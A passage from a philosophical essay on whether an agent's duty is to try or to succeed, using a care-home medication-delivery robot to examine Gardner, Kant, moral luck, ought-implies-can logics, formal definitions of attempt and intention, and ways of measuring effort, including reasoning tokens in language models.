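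Someone might reply that the non-swimmer is horrified because he is torn between jumping in and saving his own life. Gardner answers that this would be a real dilemma only if jumping in had some chance of working. It has none, so the rescue gives him no reason to jump. If he wavers, he may just be unsure that jumping is hopeless.

The horror still seems like weak evidence. Someone watching the same drowning live on a screen a thousand miles away might feel it too, and it would be odd to say he has a reason to save the man. He may only wish the man would live. The telephone call is a better case, because whether the mother has heard from her son doesn't depend on how anyone feels.

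Gardner (2001), in *Obligations and Outcomes in the Law of Torts*, has a stronger argument. Trying to avoid injuring someone means acting in a certain way because it should help to avoid the injury. The fact that it should help is a reason to act that way only if there is a reason to avoid the injury. So if success never mattered, trying wouldn't matter either. The ramp's 0.9 chance of success counts in its favour only because it matters whether the dose arrives.

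This shows that there are reasons to succeed, but not that there are duties to. Gardner admits that a duty to try could rest on a mere reason to succeed, which is the position Zimmerman found in Mason's earlier work.

### Kant's argument

A duty, for Gardner, is a reason with two special features. It is *categorical*, meaning that it applies whatever the agent's current goals are, and *mandatory*, meaning that it rules out acting on at least some of the reasons against it. If he has invited friends to dinner, he has a duty to shop for food even if he no longer feels like company, and he may have to disregard the fact that shopping will leave him overdrawn. The argument he finds in Kant turns on the categorical feature:

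1. The only source of unconditional value in our actions is the good will.
2. The good will affects only the part of our actions that consists in trying to do good.
3. Doing one's duty has unconditional value.
4. So there is no duty to succeed, but only a duty to try, unless trying entails success.

The exception in the last step covers tasks that consist only of trying. If someone asks you to try your hardest, you do what they ask just by trying your hardest. The exception doesn't cover easy tasks, because even a lift that has never broken down could break down today.

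Kant accepts that people can do their duty out of spite or fear, so the third step of his argument can't mean that every performance of a duty has moral value. Gardner takes it to mean that a good will is always *enough* for doing one's duty. Only people who lack a good will can then violate a duty through bad luck. On one reading of negligence law, for example, a careless driver breaches his duty only if he injures someone. Kant's argument allows this, since a driver who takes proper care doesn't breach the duty even if he injures someone. It excludes only duties that someone could violate without any fault, which lawyers call strict liability.

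Kant also sets a high standard for trying, so doing one's personal best isn't always an excuse. Suppose a habitual liar says he tries as hard as he can to be truthful, but his instinct for self-preservation always overrides the effort. On Gardner's reading, Kant would reply that this isn't enough. The standard is what a person of good will would do, and such a person can always avoid lying, because nobody lies by accident.

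Gardner describes two kinds of duty that combine trying and succeeding. The next table compares them with the simple kinds in three cases: a robot that makes a good attempt to deliver the dose and fails, a robot that brings it by accident with the laundry, and a robot that never sets off.

| Duty | Tries and fails | Succeeds without trying | Does neither | Does Kant's argument allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
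| To succeed | Violated | Met | Violated | No |
| To try | Met | Violated | Violated | Yes |
| To succeed by trying | Violated | Violated | Violated | No |
| Not to fail for want of trying | Met | Met | Violated | Yes |

A duty not to fail through lack of trying is the easiest to meet, and it may be what many people mean by an everyday order. They don't mind how the dose is delivered, and they won't complain if a proper attempt fails.

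### Why the argument fails

Kant has good reason to emphasize the will. Someone who tells the truth only because he is paid to isn't honest, and the payment doesn't make his act morally better. Gardner agrees, but thinks this makes a good will a condition of moral value rather than its source. An honest person answering a question pays attention to whether the answer is true, not to his own honesty, and sees the value in the act itself. If a good will is only a condition, the value could still belong either to the effort alone or to the result as well.

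Kant can reply that a truly moral person tells the truth *because it is his duty*, so he does have the good will in mind as the source of the value. Moral value then depends only on the good will. Gardner answers that this changes the meaning of "unconditional". In the first step it now means "dependent on nothing else", but a duty only has to be independent of the agent's goals and can depend on other things. For example, the duty to shop for dinner lapses on Christmas Day if every shop is shut, because going out would not provide any food. The argument therefore uses "unconditional" in two senses, and its conclusion doesn't follow.

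He then uses the dinner to illustrate a duty to succeed. If a car hits him on the way to the supermarket, or the police wrongly arrest him at the checkout, he may still have violated his duty to do the shopping. If the shops are shut, he still owes his guests a dinner and has to take them to a restaurant. If that is impossible too, he will violate his duty to entertain them, even though he tried.

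Zimmerman would say that the host in the car accident has violated nothing, and the example gives him no reason to change his mind. Gardner claims only that nobody has given a good reason to think that there can't be duties to succeed, but even this is too strong. In the earlier paper, Gardner calls Kant's objection the only serious one anyone has raised, which overlooks Prichard's argument from ignorance. That argument has less force, though, against a rule that only determines whether the patient is still owed a dose.

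Some people also reject duties to succeed because it would be unfair to punish someone who did everything right. Gardner replies that the remedy is to drop the punishment and keep the duty. Slavkovik and colleagues' scheme likewise treats sanctions separately from violations.

### Orders that nobody can carry out

The slogan "ought implies can" means that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. If it is true, a robot in a broken lift may have no duty left to violate. Gardner accepts only a very weak version, on which it must be possible *in principle* to act on a reason. This rules out an order to be in two rooms at once, but not an order that one particular robot can't carry out. He thinks that in the clifftop case, the impossibility of success removes the reason to try but not the reason to succeed.

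The logicians van Berkel and Lyon (2020), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, distinguish ten principles that go by this name. They use a logic of choice in which:

- ⊗φ means that φ ought to be the case for the agent;
- ◇φ means that φ can still come true;
- [i]φ means that agent i makes a choice that guarantees φ.

Let φ be "a dose reaches room 12 by 18:00", and suppose that at 17:50 the robot is stuck in the lift and can do nothing about it. A principle clears the robot if it implies that the robot has no duty at 17:50 to bring about φ.

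| Ought implies | In symbols | Does it clear the robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility | ⊗φ → ¬⊗¬φ | No |
| Actual possibility | ⊗φ → ◇φ | Only if nothing can now get a dose there in time |
| Ability | ⊗φ → ◇[i]φ | Yes |
| Violability | ⊗φ → ◇¬φ | No |
| Refrainability | ⊗φ → ◇[i]¬[i]φ | No |
| Opportunity | ⊗φ → (◇φ ∧ ◇¬φ) | Only if nothing can now get a dose there in time |
| Ability and opportunity | ⊗φ → (◇[i]φ ∧ ◇φ ∧ ◇¬φ) | Yes |
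| Control | ⊗φ → (◇[i]φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ) | Yes |
| Being normatively possible | ⊗φ → ⊗◇φ | No |
| Being normatively able | ⊗φ → ⊗◇[i]φ | No |

Logical possibility excludes only contradictory duties, such as duties both to get the dose to room 12 and to keep it away. Actual possibility doesn't depend on who makes φ true, so it doesn't clear the robot if a technician might restart the lift or a nurse might bring another dose. Violability and refrainability require that the duty can go unmet, as it can when the lift is broken. The last two require only that delivery ought to be possible, or that the robot ought to be able to secure it, which implies that the lift ought to work, not that the robot has no duty.

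Only the three principles that mention ability or control clear the robot regardless of what other people can do. Van Berkel and Lyon don't say which of the ten principles is right, but they show that some imply others. The ability principle, for instance, implies the principles of logical and actual possibility. The standard version of this logic includes the ability principle.

The ability principle clears far too many robots. "Ability" here means having a choice that guarantees the result, and even calling the nurse works only 95% of the time. So before the robot entered the lift, it had no duty to deliver the dose, and a robot that never leaves its dock has no such duty either. In a footnote, Gardner warns against confusing the capacity to do something with the capacity to guarantee it. A robot that can take the ramp can deliver the dose in the ordinary sense of "can", even though something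 might still go wrong.

Using the ordinary sense doesn't solve everything, because it also matters *when* the robot has to be able to deliver. If a duty lapsed as soon as it became impossible to meet, hardly anyone could violate a rule by missing a deadline. By 17:59, the robot that stayed at its dock can't reach room 12 in time either, so its duty would lapse just before it fell due. A more sensible version of the principle asks what the agent could do when the order took effect. It gives different answers in three cases:

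- The robot in the lift could have taken the ramp, so the principle doesn't clear it. If the order demanded success, the robot violated it.
- If the order arrives at 17:59 and the journey takes five minutes, the principle clears the robot. The fault lies with whoever sent the order so late.
- If the battery was already too low when the order arrived, the principle clears the robot of the duty to deliver, but not of its earlier duty to charge.

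### Two robots that make the same choice

Suppose two robots in different wings of the care home have the same order and the same evidence, and both take the ramp. One gets through, and the other is stopped by a blocked door. If the order requires success, only the first has complied, even though both robots knew and chose the same things.

Philosophers call such cases moral luck. In *Moral Luck*, Nagel (1979) says it occurs when a significant part of what someone does depends on factors beyond his control, but we still judge him morally for it. People can be lucky in their character, the situations they face, the causes that shape their choices and how their actions turn out. The two robots differ only in the last of these.

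In one of Nagel's examples, a truck driver runs over a child. If the driver was entirely without fault, he will feel terrible, but he has nothing to blame himself for. If he сontributed to the death by neglecting to have his brakes checked, he will blame himself for it, although he would have blamed himself only slightly if no child had run into the road. Nagel counts only the negligent driver as a case of bad moral luck.

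The robots on the ramp are like the faultless driver. A parallel to the negligent driver would be two robots that neglect to charge. One finds the corridor clear and arrives with its battery almost empty. The other has to wait for a trolley and runs out of power. Nagel suggests that in such cases we judge blame by multiplying the degree of fault by the seriousness of the outcome. The robots on the ramp would then get no blame, since their degree of fault is zero. This formula can't be exactly right, though, because it also gives no blame to a negligent agent who does no harm, and Nagel says that the lucky negligent driver would blame himself a little.

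It does seem irrational to blame the second robot more than the first because of a trolley. But if we ignore everything that an agent doesn't control, we must also ignore the character and causes behind its choice, and eventually nothing is left to judge. Nagel thinks that this problem may have no solution. Gardner reads him as offering a *reductio*, an argument whose absurd conclusion shows that a premise is false. That reading is hard to reconcile with Nagel's statement that it would be a mistake to reject the demand for control just because its results are unacceptable. Still, Gardner makes the good point that everything an agent does is a matter of luck compared with *some* baseline, so anyone who objects to judging results has to say why judgement should stop at trying.

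The philosopher Bernard Williams made the bolder claim that whether a choice was rationally justified can depend partly on whether it succeeds. His example is a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint in Tahiti without knowing whether he will become great. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, if Williams is right, either moral value is sometimes a matter of luck or it isn't the supreme kind of value. Nagel objects that if success determines only how the painter feels about his life, and doesn't let him justify himself to others, those feelings needn't be moral ones.

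Williams's claim would imply that one robot in the care home was justified in taking the ramp and the other was not. The three-drugs case is a good reason to resist this. If Jill had gambled on drug B and cured her patient, the cure would not have justified the gamble.

According to Demirtas (2025), in *Drawing a Line*, the most popular position is now to reject moral luck in how things turn out while accepting other kinds, though some critics think this is unstable. Kant's own position is less clear than his reputation suggests. Hartman, in *Kant Does Not Deny Resultant Moral Luck*, argues that the passage on the good will doesn't support the usual reading, that Kant denies moral luck in outcomes. This fits Gardner's view that Kant left some room for luck.

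Much of this dispute is about blame, and a duty to succeed doesn't depend on how the question of blame is settled. The robot at the blocked door can violate the order and be no more to blame than the other robot. Gardner likewise says that when people fail in a duty to succeed, the failure does not by itself reflect badly on anyone.

### When someone pushes the robot over a line

An agent can usually comply with a prohibition by doing nothing, but it can still try to comply and fail. For example, a care home might tell its robot not to cross a yellow line outside the treatment room, and a visitor might then shove the robot across it.

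Gardner treats a strict prohibition on injuring people as a plain duty to succeed. A drunk driver who swerves past a pedestrian obeys it if the pedestrian happens not to step off the pavement. Someone who spends all day wrapping a person in cotton wool violates it if the person has an unprecedented allergic reaction. The legal theorist Alan Brudner objected that strict liability demands unlimited care. Gardner replies that it doesn't demand care at all, and that beyond some point more care makes failure more likely. Someone who chooses each step carefully while walking over hot coals burns his feet for longer. Similarly, a robot that keeps stopping near the line to check its position may be more likely to be shoved.

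But an agent can violate even a strict prohibition on injuring someone only by doing something. Gardner uses killing to explain this. The victim's death is a *part* of killing him, since nobody has killed him until he dies, but it is only a *consequence* of trying to kill him. A duty not to kill is therefore a duty about results, but violating it still requires causing the death by acting. If the rule forbids the robot to *cross* the line, a robot that skids over it while turning on a wet floor has violated the rule, because its own driving took it across. A parked robot has not violated it if a visitor shoves it across.

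The rule may instead be about where the robot *is*. Van Berkel and Lyon point out that a strong gust of wind can violate an obligation to have a window open. Their notation separates three versions of the rule, if p stands for "the robot is over the line":

| The robot ought | In symbols | A visitor pushes it over | It skids over | It drives close, but stays on its side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not to be over the line | ⊗¬p | Violated | Violated | Met |
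| not to guarantee that it is over the line | ⊗¬[i]p | Met | Met | Met |
| to guarantee that it is not over the line | ⊗[i]¬p | Violated | Violated | Violated |

None of these matches the ordinary rule against crossing, which the skidding robot violates and the pushed robot doesn't. The second version is too lenient, because driving near the line on a wet floor doesn't guarantee a skid. The third is too strict, because a robot can violate it without crossing. If a visitor can push the robot across the line from anywhere in the corridor, the robot can't guarantee that it will stay on its side, so the ability principle would imply that it has no duty to stay there.

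Nagel lists physical force and involuntary movement among the things that excuse people from moral judgement. Being pushed excuses the robot only if the rule is about position, because the robot has not violated a rule that is only about crossing.

Which rule the care home needs depends on what the line is for. If it marks the edge of a sterile area, the staff have to clean the floor whether the robot drove in or a visitor pushed it, so a rule about position makes sense. If the line is there to stop robots from barging in on patients, a rule against crossing is enough, though it should also require a robot to leave if it ends up on the wrong side. If a robot could reverse out but stays, the push no longer explains why it is there.

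## What counts as trying, and whether a robot can try

A duty to try is only as clear as the notion of trying. According to the overview of the subject on PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, there is nothing like a consensus on what trying is. Some philosophers think it is a special act of the will. Others think it is just what an intention normally causes. Logicians and computer scientists have had to be more exact, and their definitions are a good starting point because we can apply them to the robot's four options.

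### Any action that might work

*Social Practices* (Dignum, 2022), a formal model of shared routines such as taking the children to school, gives the weakest definition of trying. An agent attempts a result if it does something after which the result *may* hold. Dignum includes attempts in the model because a failed attempt shows that someone tried to keep to the routine and couldn't, which can have different consequences from not trying.

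Taking the lift, taking the ramp and calling the nurse all count as attempts to deliver the dose. But taking the lift also counts as an attempt *not* to deliver it, since that may happen too. And because Dignum's logic leaves open what everyone else is doing at the same time, a robot charging at its dock attempts delivery if a stranger might bring the dose meanwhile. A stricter notion in the same paper, *purpose*, requires that the agent has the result as its goal and believes the action will achieve it. This rules out the charging robot, but it also rules out a robot that takes the ramp believing it has a 0.9 chance of success, because that robot believes only that it will probably succeed.

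A loose definition of trying can do practical harm. *Tracking and managing deemed abilities* (Troquard, 2021) describes a system that records what each agent can do. If an agent attempts something and fails, the system stops treating it as able to do it until new evidence confirms the ability. Troquard leaves "attempt" undefined. Under Dignum's definition, the system could stop treating a robot as able to make deliveries because it charged its battery. Even with a better definition, one failed trip in a lift that works six times out of ten would have the same effect, and Troquard admits that a realistic system should be less hasty.

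These definitions mostly ignore why the agent acts. Gardner defines trying as acting because one supposes the action will contribute to success. The robot that brings the dose by accident with the laundry isn't trying to deliver it. A robot that takes the lift because it thinks the lift will get the dose there is trying, even if it is wrong. Gardner's definition doesn't require the agent to have a good chance of success or to choose the best means available.

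### The best available chance

Broersen (2011), in *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic stit Logic*, requires exactly that. The logic belongs to the same family as van Berkel and Lyon's, in which an agent acts by making a choice that guarantees a result. Such a choice can't fail, so Broersen adds beliefs. Suppose someone chooses to open a door, thinking it unlikely that anybody is holding it shut, but somebody is. He knows what he chose and is mistaken only about what the other person chose. The definition of an attempt builds on this idea:

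1. Each agent has several choices open to it. All agents choose at once, and their choices together settle what happens next. "Nature" can be one of the agents, so a lift breakdown can be nature's choice.
2. An agent is certain of its own choice but has only probabilities for the choices of others. For each of the other agents, these add up to 1.
3. The chance of success of a choice *c* for a result φ, written CoS(*c*, φ), is the total probability of all the combinations of other agents' choices that lead to φ when the agent chooses *c*. Agents choose independently, so the probability of a combination is the product of the separate probabilities.
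4. The choice *c* is an attempt at φ if CoS(*c*′, φ) ≤ CoS(*c*, φ) for every choice *c*′ open to the agent, and CoS(*c*″, φ) < CoS(*c*, φ) for at least one choice *c*″.

An action is an attempt to achieve something if none of the agent's other options has a better chance of achieving it and at least one has a worse chance. Broersen (2014), in *A stit Logic Analysis of Morally Lucky and Legally Lucky Action Outcomes*, gives an example in which an agent thinks that someone else will make one of three choices, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. One of the agent's two options works if the other person makes either of the last two choices, so its chance is 0.4, while the other works only in the 0.3 case. Taking the first option is an attempt, though it will probably fail. Buying a lottery ticket is likewise an attempt to win the jackpot, because not buying one gives no chance of winning.

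Because an attempt requires a worse alternative, no choice can be an attempt at both a result φ and its opposite, not-φ. The chance of not-φ is 1 minus the chance of φ, so a choice that had the highest chance of each would also have the lowest chance of φ. Every choice would then have the same chance of φ, and none could be worse.

Under Broersen's definition, only calling the nurse counts as an attempt to deliver the dose in the care home, because no other option has as good a chance of success. A robot that takes the ramp, with a 0.9 chance of getting there, hasn't attempted delivery, whereas someone with a one-in-a-million lottery ticket has attempted to win. If the nurse goes off duty, taking the ramp becomes an attempt. If someone then closes the ramp, taking the lift becomes one. Attempting, in this sense, means doing the most one can for a result, regardless of the drawbacks. This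 is close to what Zimmerman's Third Answer requires of the robot if one considers only the order, except that Broersen uses the agent's beliefs and Zimmerman uses its evidence. For Broersen, if a robot wrongly believes that the lift works 99 times out of 100, taking the lift is its attempt.

The definition also counts too many things as attempts, because it ignores reasons. Calling the nurse has the best chance of delivering the dose and also the best chance of interrupting her round, so a robot that calls her counts as attempting both. A more worrying case, in the later paper, is a man who drives home drunk. Broersen gives him an even worse option, the one most likely to end with his hitting someone or being stopped, so that driving home doesn't count as an attempt to hit anyone. If his only options were to drive or take a taxi, driving home would count as an attempt to hit someone.

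### What a threshold would change

Broersen's logic can also describe a choice that the agent believes will succeed with probability at least *k*. If *k* is 0.8, taking the ramp and calling the nurse both qualify, whether or not other options are available.

| Option | Chance | Might work (Dignum) | Chosen because it should help (Gardner) | Best chance (Broersen) | Chance of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
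| Stay put | 0 | No | No | No | No |
| Take the lift | 0.6 | Yes | Depends on the reason | No | No |
| Take the ramp | 0.9 | Yes | Depends on the reason | No | Yes |
| Call the nurse | 0.95 | Yes | Depends on the reason | Yes | Yes |

A threshold doesn't make a good definition of trying, though. No sensible threshold would count buying the lottery ticket as trying to win. If *k* is 0.5 or lower, one choice can count as trying for both a result and its opposite, as in the lift example when *k* is 0.4. A choice can also meet the threshold for each of several results without meeting it for all of them together. If a choice has at least a 0.9 chance of delivering each of two doses, Broersen's rules guarantee only a 0.8 chance of delivering both, and with ten doses they guarantee no chance above zero of delivering them all.

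The threshold makes more sense as part of the rule. Broersen distinguishes a duty to attempt a result from a duty to make a choice with at least a given chance of achieving it. A care home could require at least a 0.8 chance of success and fault the robot for taking the lift, without having to claim that it never tried.

### Good choices with bad outcomes

The later paper uses these tools to explain luck, which Broersen treats as a mismatch, judged by some rule, between an agent's choice and its outcome. If the robot calls the nurse and the nurse is held up, the robot has made a good choice with a bad outcome. On the evening when the robot stays at its dock and a stranger brings the dose, its choice is bad but the outcome is good.

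The drunk driver is the main example. He has had ten beers and drives home very carefully. In one version the police stop him after a kilometre, measure 0.15% alcohol in his blood and fine him 300 euros. In the other version he kills a pedestrian at the same point, with the same alcohol in his blood, and a court convicts him of involuntary manslaughter. He took the same risk both times. Broersen's answer is that moral rules and legal rules attach violations to different things. For a duty to attempt φ, they work like this:

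- Under the moral version, an agent that doesn't attempt φ has committed a violation, whatever happens next.
- Under the legal version, an agent that doesn't attempt φ has committed a violation if φ then fails to come about.

The legal version expresses Gardner's duty not to fail for want of trying, but in different notation. The robot that stays at its dock while a stranger brings the dose violates the moral version but not the legal one. The robot that calls the nurse violates neither, even if no dose arrives.

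Broersen then simplifies the legal ban on taking a risk so that it applies only to choices that *guarantee* the bad result. This must be a mistake, since driving drunk doesn't guarantee hitting anyone, and the simplified ban would let the driver who killed someone go free.

Broersen concludes that moral luck in outcomes doesn't exist, and that people believe in it because the law has shaped their moral judgement. That conclusion is built into the definitions, so anyone who thinks, as Nagel suggests we do, that outcomes affect moral judgement will reject the moral version of them from the start. Broersen's explanation of why legal penalties depend on outcomes is more useful. Courts can't see what risk someone thought he was taking, and even when two drivers have identical blood tests, they may suspect that the one who killed someone took the greater risk. The public also expects a heavier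 penalty for a death, which Broersen admits is a kind of scapegoating. The evidential reason is weaker for robots. If the care home's robot logs the probabilities it used, nobody has to guess from an empty bedside table how big a risk it took.

### Trying the impossible

On Broersen's definition, an agent can't attempt a result if it thinks that no option has any chance of success, because then no option is better than another. Gardner agrees that nobody can try to do what he sees is futile. The non-swimmer on the clifftop might jump to express his love for the drowning man, but that reason alone wouldn't make the jump a rescue attempt.

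In *Trying*, McGinn argues for a general limit on the will, which is that people can't try to do what they believe they can't do. Someone who believes he can't jump to the moon can try to jump part of the way, or pretend to try to jump there, but he can't actually try to. A man who believes he is paralysed won't walk, even if he is wrong, because he can't try to. Prichard's paralysed man can still try, because he doesn't know he is paralysed. McGinn also thinks that people can't try to do what they believe they can't avoid, such as closing an eyelid that they feel closing by reflex. Broersen's requirement that there be a worse alternative has much the same effect.

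Holguín and Lederman (2024), in *Trying without fail*, think this gets trying wrong. They first point out that people use "try" in more and less demanding senses. Someone can beat a weak tennis player "without even trying", though in another sense he obviously tried to win. Suppose you train for Everest and buy tickets to Nepal, but a pandemic stops the trip. You would mislead a stranger by saying that you had tried to climb it, but if a friend asks whether you *even tried*, you can truthfully say yes. They are interested in the most permissive sense, in which any amount of effort could be enough. In this sense, the robot that rolls off its dock at 17:59 may well have tried. A nurse who complains that it didn't even try is using a more demanding sense.

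Their main example is a brick wall that you are certain you can't push over. They say you can still try to push it over, for exercise or to prove that you aren't strong enough. McGinn would say that you are only acting as if you were trying. But suppose a company wants to show its shareholders that its walls don't topple. If the person pushing only pretends to try, the demonstration is a fraud. And if the wall did fall, it would be strange for him to say that he hadn't been trying to push it over. People also don't seem to stretch other verbs this way. Nobody would say that he had *decided* to push over a wall that he was sure would stand.

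Holguín and Lederman argue that when people seem unable even to begin trying something, such as lifting a rock while staying still, they just haven't thought of a way to try. Asked to lift the rock using only their minds, most people will stare at it, scrunch up their faces and imagine it rising.

They also deny that trying requires wanting or intending to succeed. Suppose you are playing chess against a friend who has a 99% chance of beating you. Losing would devastate him, but so would noticing that you weren't trying your hardest. You don't care about winning for its own sake, so the sensible thing is to try your hardest to win while hoping you don't. You would then be trying to win without wanting or intending to.

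The wall demonstration seems enough to show that McGinn's limit is too strict for the permissive sense, but it matters less for the dose order. Holguín and Lederman think it plausible that when all of a rational agent's reasons for trying are also reasons for succeeding, the agent tries only if it wants and intends to succeed and thinks success is possible. The robot's only reason to push at a jammed door is to get the dose through. The dispute would matter if a nurse told it to try the door anyway, perhaps because she doubted its judgement that the door wouldn't move.

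Holguín and Lederman also argue that trying to try to do something is the same as trying to do it, whereas McGinn thinks that nobody can try to try at all. Either way, nobody can try to try and fail. Ross gave up duties to produce results because outside events can make any effort fail. A duty to try, at least in the permissive sense, avoids that problem, because an agent can violate it only by not trying. An agent can still be unable to try. Holguín and Lederman imagine a brain implant that would kill someone just before he tried to do a certain thing. A robot whose software crashes before it reads the order is in a similar position.

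### Whether a robot can try

Wong (2025) complains that writers on artificial agents assume that these systems can act, without asking whether or how they can. The logics of attempt make the same assumption. In Broersen's models, anything with options and probabilities can be an agent. But if trying means acting for a reason, as Gardner thinks, we need some way to tell what reason a machine is acting for.

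Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, offer a test for intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it wouldn't have acted as it did had its action made no difference to that outcome. They assume that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The test holds the outcome fixed as it would have been with the action, then checks whether some alternative becomes at least as good as that action.

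Suppose a dose delivered in time is worth 20 in the units of the table of costs. The middle column gives the value of each option in the ordinary case. The last column gives its value if the dose has a 0.9 chance of arriving whatever the robot does, the same chance it would have by the ramp.

| Option | Ordinary case | Arrival held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 18 |
| Take the lift | 11 | 17 |
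| Take the ramp | 15 | 15 |
| Call the nurse | 10 | 9 |

Ordinarily the robot takes the ramp, but it would stay at its dock if taking the ramp made no difference to whether the dose arrived. So it took the ramp in order to affect that outcome. Under the definition, the outcome an agent intends must also be the best of those it thinks possible, so the robot intended the dose to arrive and not to go missing, even if it then met a blocked door. Similarly, a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky lung operation intended a cure and not a death.

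The test also excludes the false attempts that Broersen's definition lets in. The robot that goes to room 12 for the laundry would go anyway, so it doesn't intend to deliver the dose. The robot that calls the nurse would call her even if that didn't interrupt her round. The drunk driver would drive home even if that didn't endanger anyone. Some cases need more care. A bomber who wants two people dead might plant the bomb for either death alone, so he would stay at home only if both deaths were held fixed.

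Intending isn't quite the same as trying. Holguín and Lederman say that the person who pushes the wall for exercise is trying to push it over. But he would push it even if that couldn't affect the wall, so he doesn't intend it to fall. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner themselves prefer "hopes" to "intends" when the odds are low, as with a surgeon who has a 30% chance of curing a patient, and people can try to do what they only hope to achieve. So passing the test looks like good evidence that an agent is trying, but an agent that fails it may still be trying.

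The result also depends on how someone models the case. Suppose the robot takes the lift even though it rates the ramp higher. Compared only with staying put, taking the lift passes the test, so the robot counts as intending delivery. If the comparison includes the ramp, the robot fails, because the ramp was already better without holding anything fixed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the modeller choose the comparison and accept that people may disagree about it. Here, comparing with doing nothing seems right, since a robot that tries badly is still trying. The robot may also have no table of values to read. If its behaviour comes from a trained network, someone has to infer its aims from what it does, which is what measures of goal-directedness are for.

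The case for saying that a robot can try rests on a functional view of trying, on which an agent tries if it has a goal, acts in certain ways because it predicts that they will help, and changes course when they don't. A robot that finds a door blocked and goes back to call the nurse meets these conditions. In *A logic of intention and attempt*, Lorini and Herzig (2008) similarly give attempts a pivotal role between intention and action, though Broersen reads them as treating an attempt as a mental action that affects the world only indirectly. People also normally say that a dog scratching at a door is trying to get out, without assuming that it has a moral life.

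One objection is that the functional view leaves out what made trying matter to moral philosophers. In Ross's later work, effort is the only thing that is really a person's own. For Kant, a good will shows itself in effort. The robot took the ramp because 15 is more than 11. It didn't overcome any reluctance, and there was nothing it would rather have been doing. Its values might not even concern the patient. Suppose its engineers attached the 20 units to a sensor reading of "delivered". As long as the reading depends on the dose, the robot passes the test for the dose too, because delivering the dose is how it gets the reading. It would bring the medicine just as reliably without caring in any sense whether the patient got it.

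This is a good reason not to praise the robot, and anyone who thinks the whole point of a duty to try is to call on a good will should conclude that a robot can't have such a duty. But it doesn't show that the robot isn't trying. A porter who brings medicine only because the care home pays him is still trying to bring it. The home needs both of them to choose routes because those routes get medicine to patients, and to look for another route when one fails.

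The staff can check some of this by telling the robot at 17:30, falsely, that the dose has already reached room 12, and seeing whether it turns back. A thermostat would pass a simple version of the same check, since it switches the heating off if someone warms its sensor. But if the boiler breaks down, the thermostat has nothing else to switch on, whereas the robot at the blocked door can still call the nurse.

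## How effort could be measured

If a robot can try, it can presumably try more or less hard, so a duty to try needs some way of telling how hard it tried. No measure has general support. Massin (2024), in *The nature and difficulty of physical efforts*, reports a growing concern among researchers that they lack even a common definition of effort. One reaction he mentions is to accept that different fields use the word for different things. Everyday talk seems to be just as mixed. A nurse who complains that the robot should have made more effort might mean any of these:

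- It should have spent more energy, time or computation.
- It should have used a larger share of what it had.
- It should have picked an option with a better chance of success.
- It should have strained harder, in the way that a person feels strain.

### Spending, shares and chances

Bermúdez and Massin's *Efforts and their Feelings* sorts theories of effort into three families. Force-based theories, such as the one in Massin's *Towards a Definition of Efforts*, define effort as exerting a force against resistance in order to reach a goal. Resource-based theories define it as using a limited resource for a goal. Mediation theories define it as whatever brings an agent's performance closer to its maximum, so someone who can run at 20 km/h but runs at 10 is making a limited effort. All three treat effort as an action with a goal, so a muscle cramp isn't an effort, however much force it produces,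 and neither is a leak from a robot's battery.

The force an agent exerts is the easiest thing to measure, but it doesn't account for how strong the agent is. A child and an adult need the same force to lift the same pumpkin, though the child finds it much harder. Researchers therefore often divide the force someone exerts by the most they could exert.

The same correction works for robots. Suppose the nurse is off duty, and the lift and the ramp use up only battery charge. A weak robot has 2 units of charge left, enough for the lift (1 unit) but not the ramp (3 units). A strong robot has 30 units.

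| Robot and route | Charge spent | Share of its charge | Chance of success ÷ best chance within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robot, lift | 1 | 50% | 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1 |
| Strong robot, lift | 1 | 3% | 0.6 ÷ 0.9 = 0.67 |
| Strong robot, ramp | 3 | 10% | 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1 |

Measured by charge used, the strong robot on the ramp made the most effort and the other two tie. By share, the weak robot made by far the most. By chance, the weak robot and the strong robot on the ramp both did all they could, and only the strong robot in the lift held back. The ranking by chance seems the most sensible for a duty to try, because the strong robot in the lift gave up a much better chance to save 2 units it could easily spare. But a robot can score perfectly on this measure and still have a poor chance of succeeding. The weak robot's patient will miss his dose four times in ten. The score also doesn't reflect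 whether the robot is short of charge because it neglected to plug itself in.

With the nurse back on duty, the ramp offers about 95% of the best available chance of success (0.9 ÷ 0.95) and uses a third of the resources. A robot that takes the ramp looks slack if effort is measured by resources used, but nearly perfect if it is measured by chance of success. Most of the nurse's 9 units are presumably her own time. A robot that calls her and stays at its dock has chosen the best chance while doing almost nothing itself, so anyone who measures effort by resources has to say whose resources count.

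It isn't even clear what resource people use in mental effort. An influential theory held that willpower runs down with use, but Bermúdez and Massin report that most researchers now consider the theory a failed programme after a severe failure to replicate it. Attention may be a better candidate, since it is limited at any moment but doesn't run out.

Computation in a language model is much easier to count. A model that reasons before it answers produces a stream of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026), researchers widely treat the number of tokens as a direct proxy for computation. Companies also offer a "reasoning effort" setting, but it works differently from one model to another, and companies sometimes disclose only part of how it works (*What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, 2026).

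Using more tokens often improves results very little. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models on puzzles of increasing difficulty. Kimi K2 consistently used the most tokens but did no better than GPT-5, which was the most accurate model at every level and the most efficient with tokens. Token counts rose as accuracy fell, mainly because harder puzzles take longer, so long reasoning may only show that the problem was hard.

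*MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, varied the effort setting for five models. Going from medium to high added 0.045 to GPT-5.4's score and 0.023 to Claude Sonnet 5's, while GPT-6 Astra did slightly worse. Lifting a 3,000-word limit on the answers raised the average score by 0.098, more than any of the five models gained from the higher setting. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* also cites a public leaderboard on which higher effort settings reduced accuracy in most runs.

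More effort doesn't always improve people's performance either. Bermúdez and Massin mention a trick question about the price of a bat and a ball, which people can work hard at and still get wrong. They also mention "the yips", in which athletes perform worse because they try to control movements better left to habit. Both examples count against mediation theories, which assume that more effort brings better performance.

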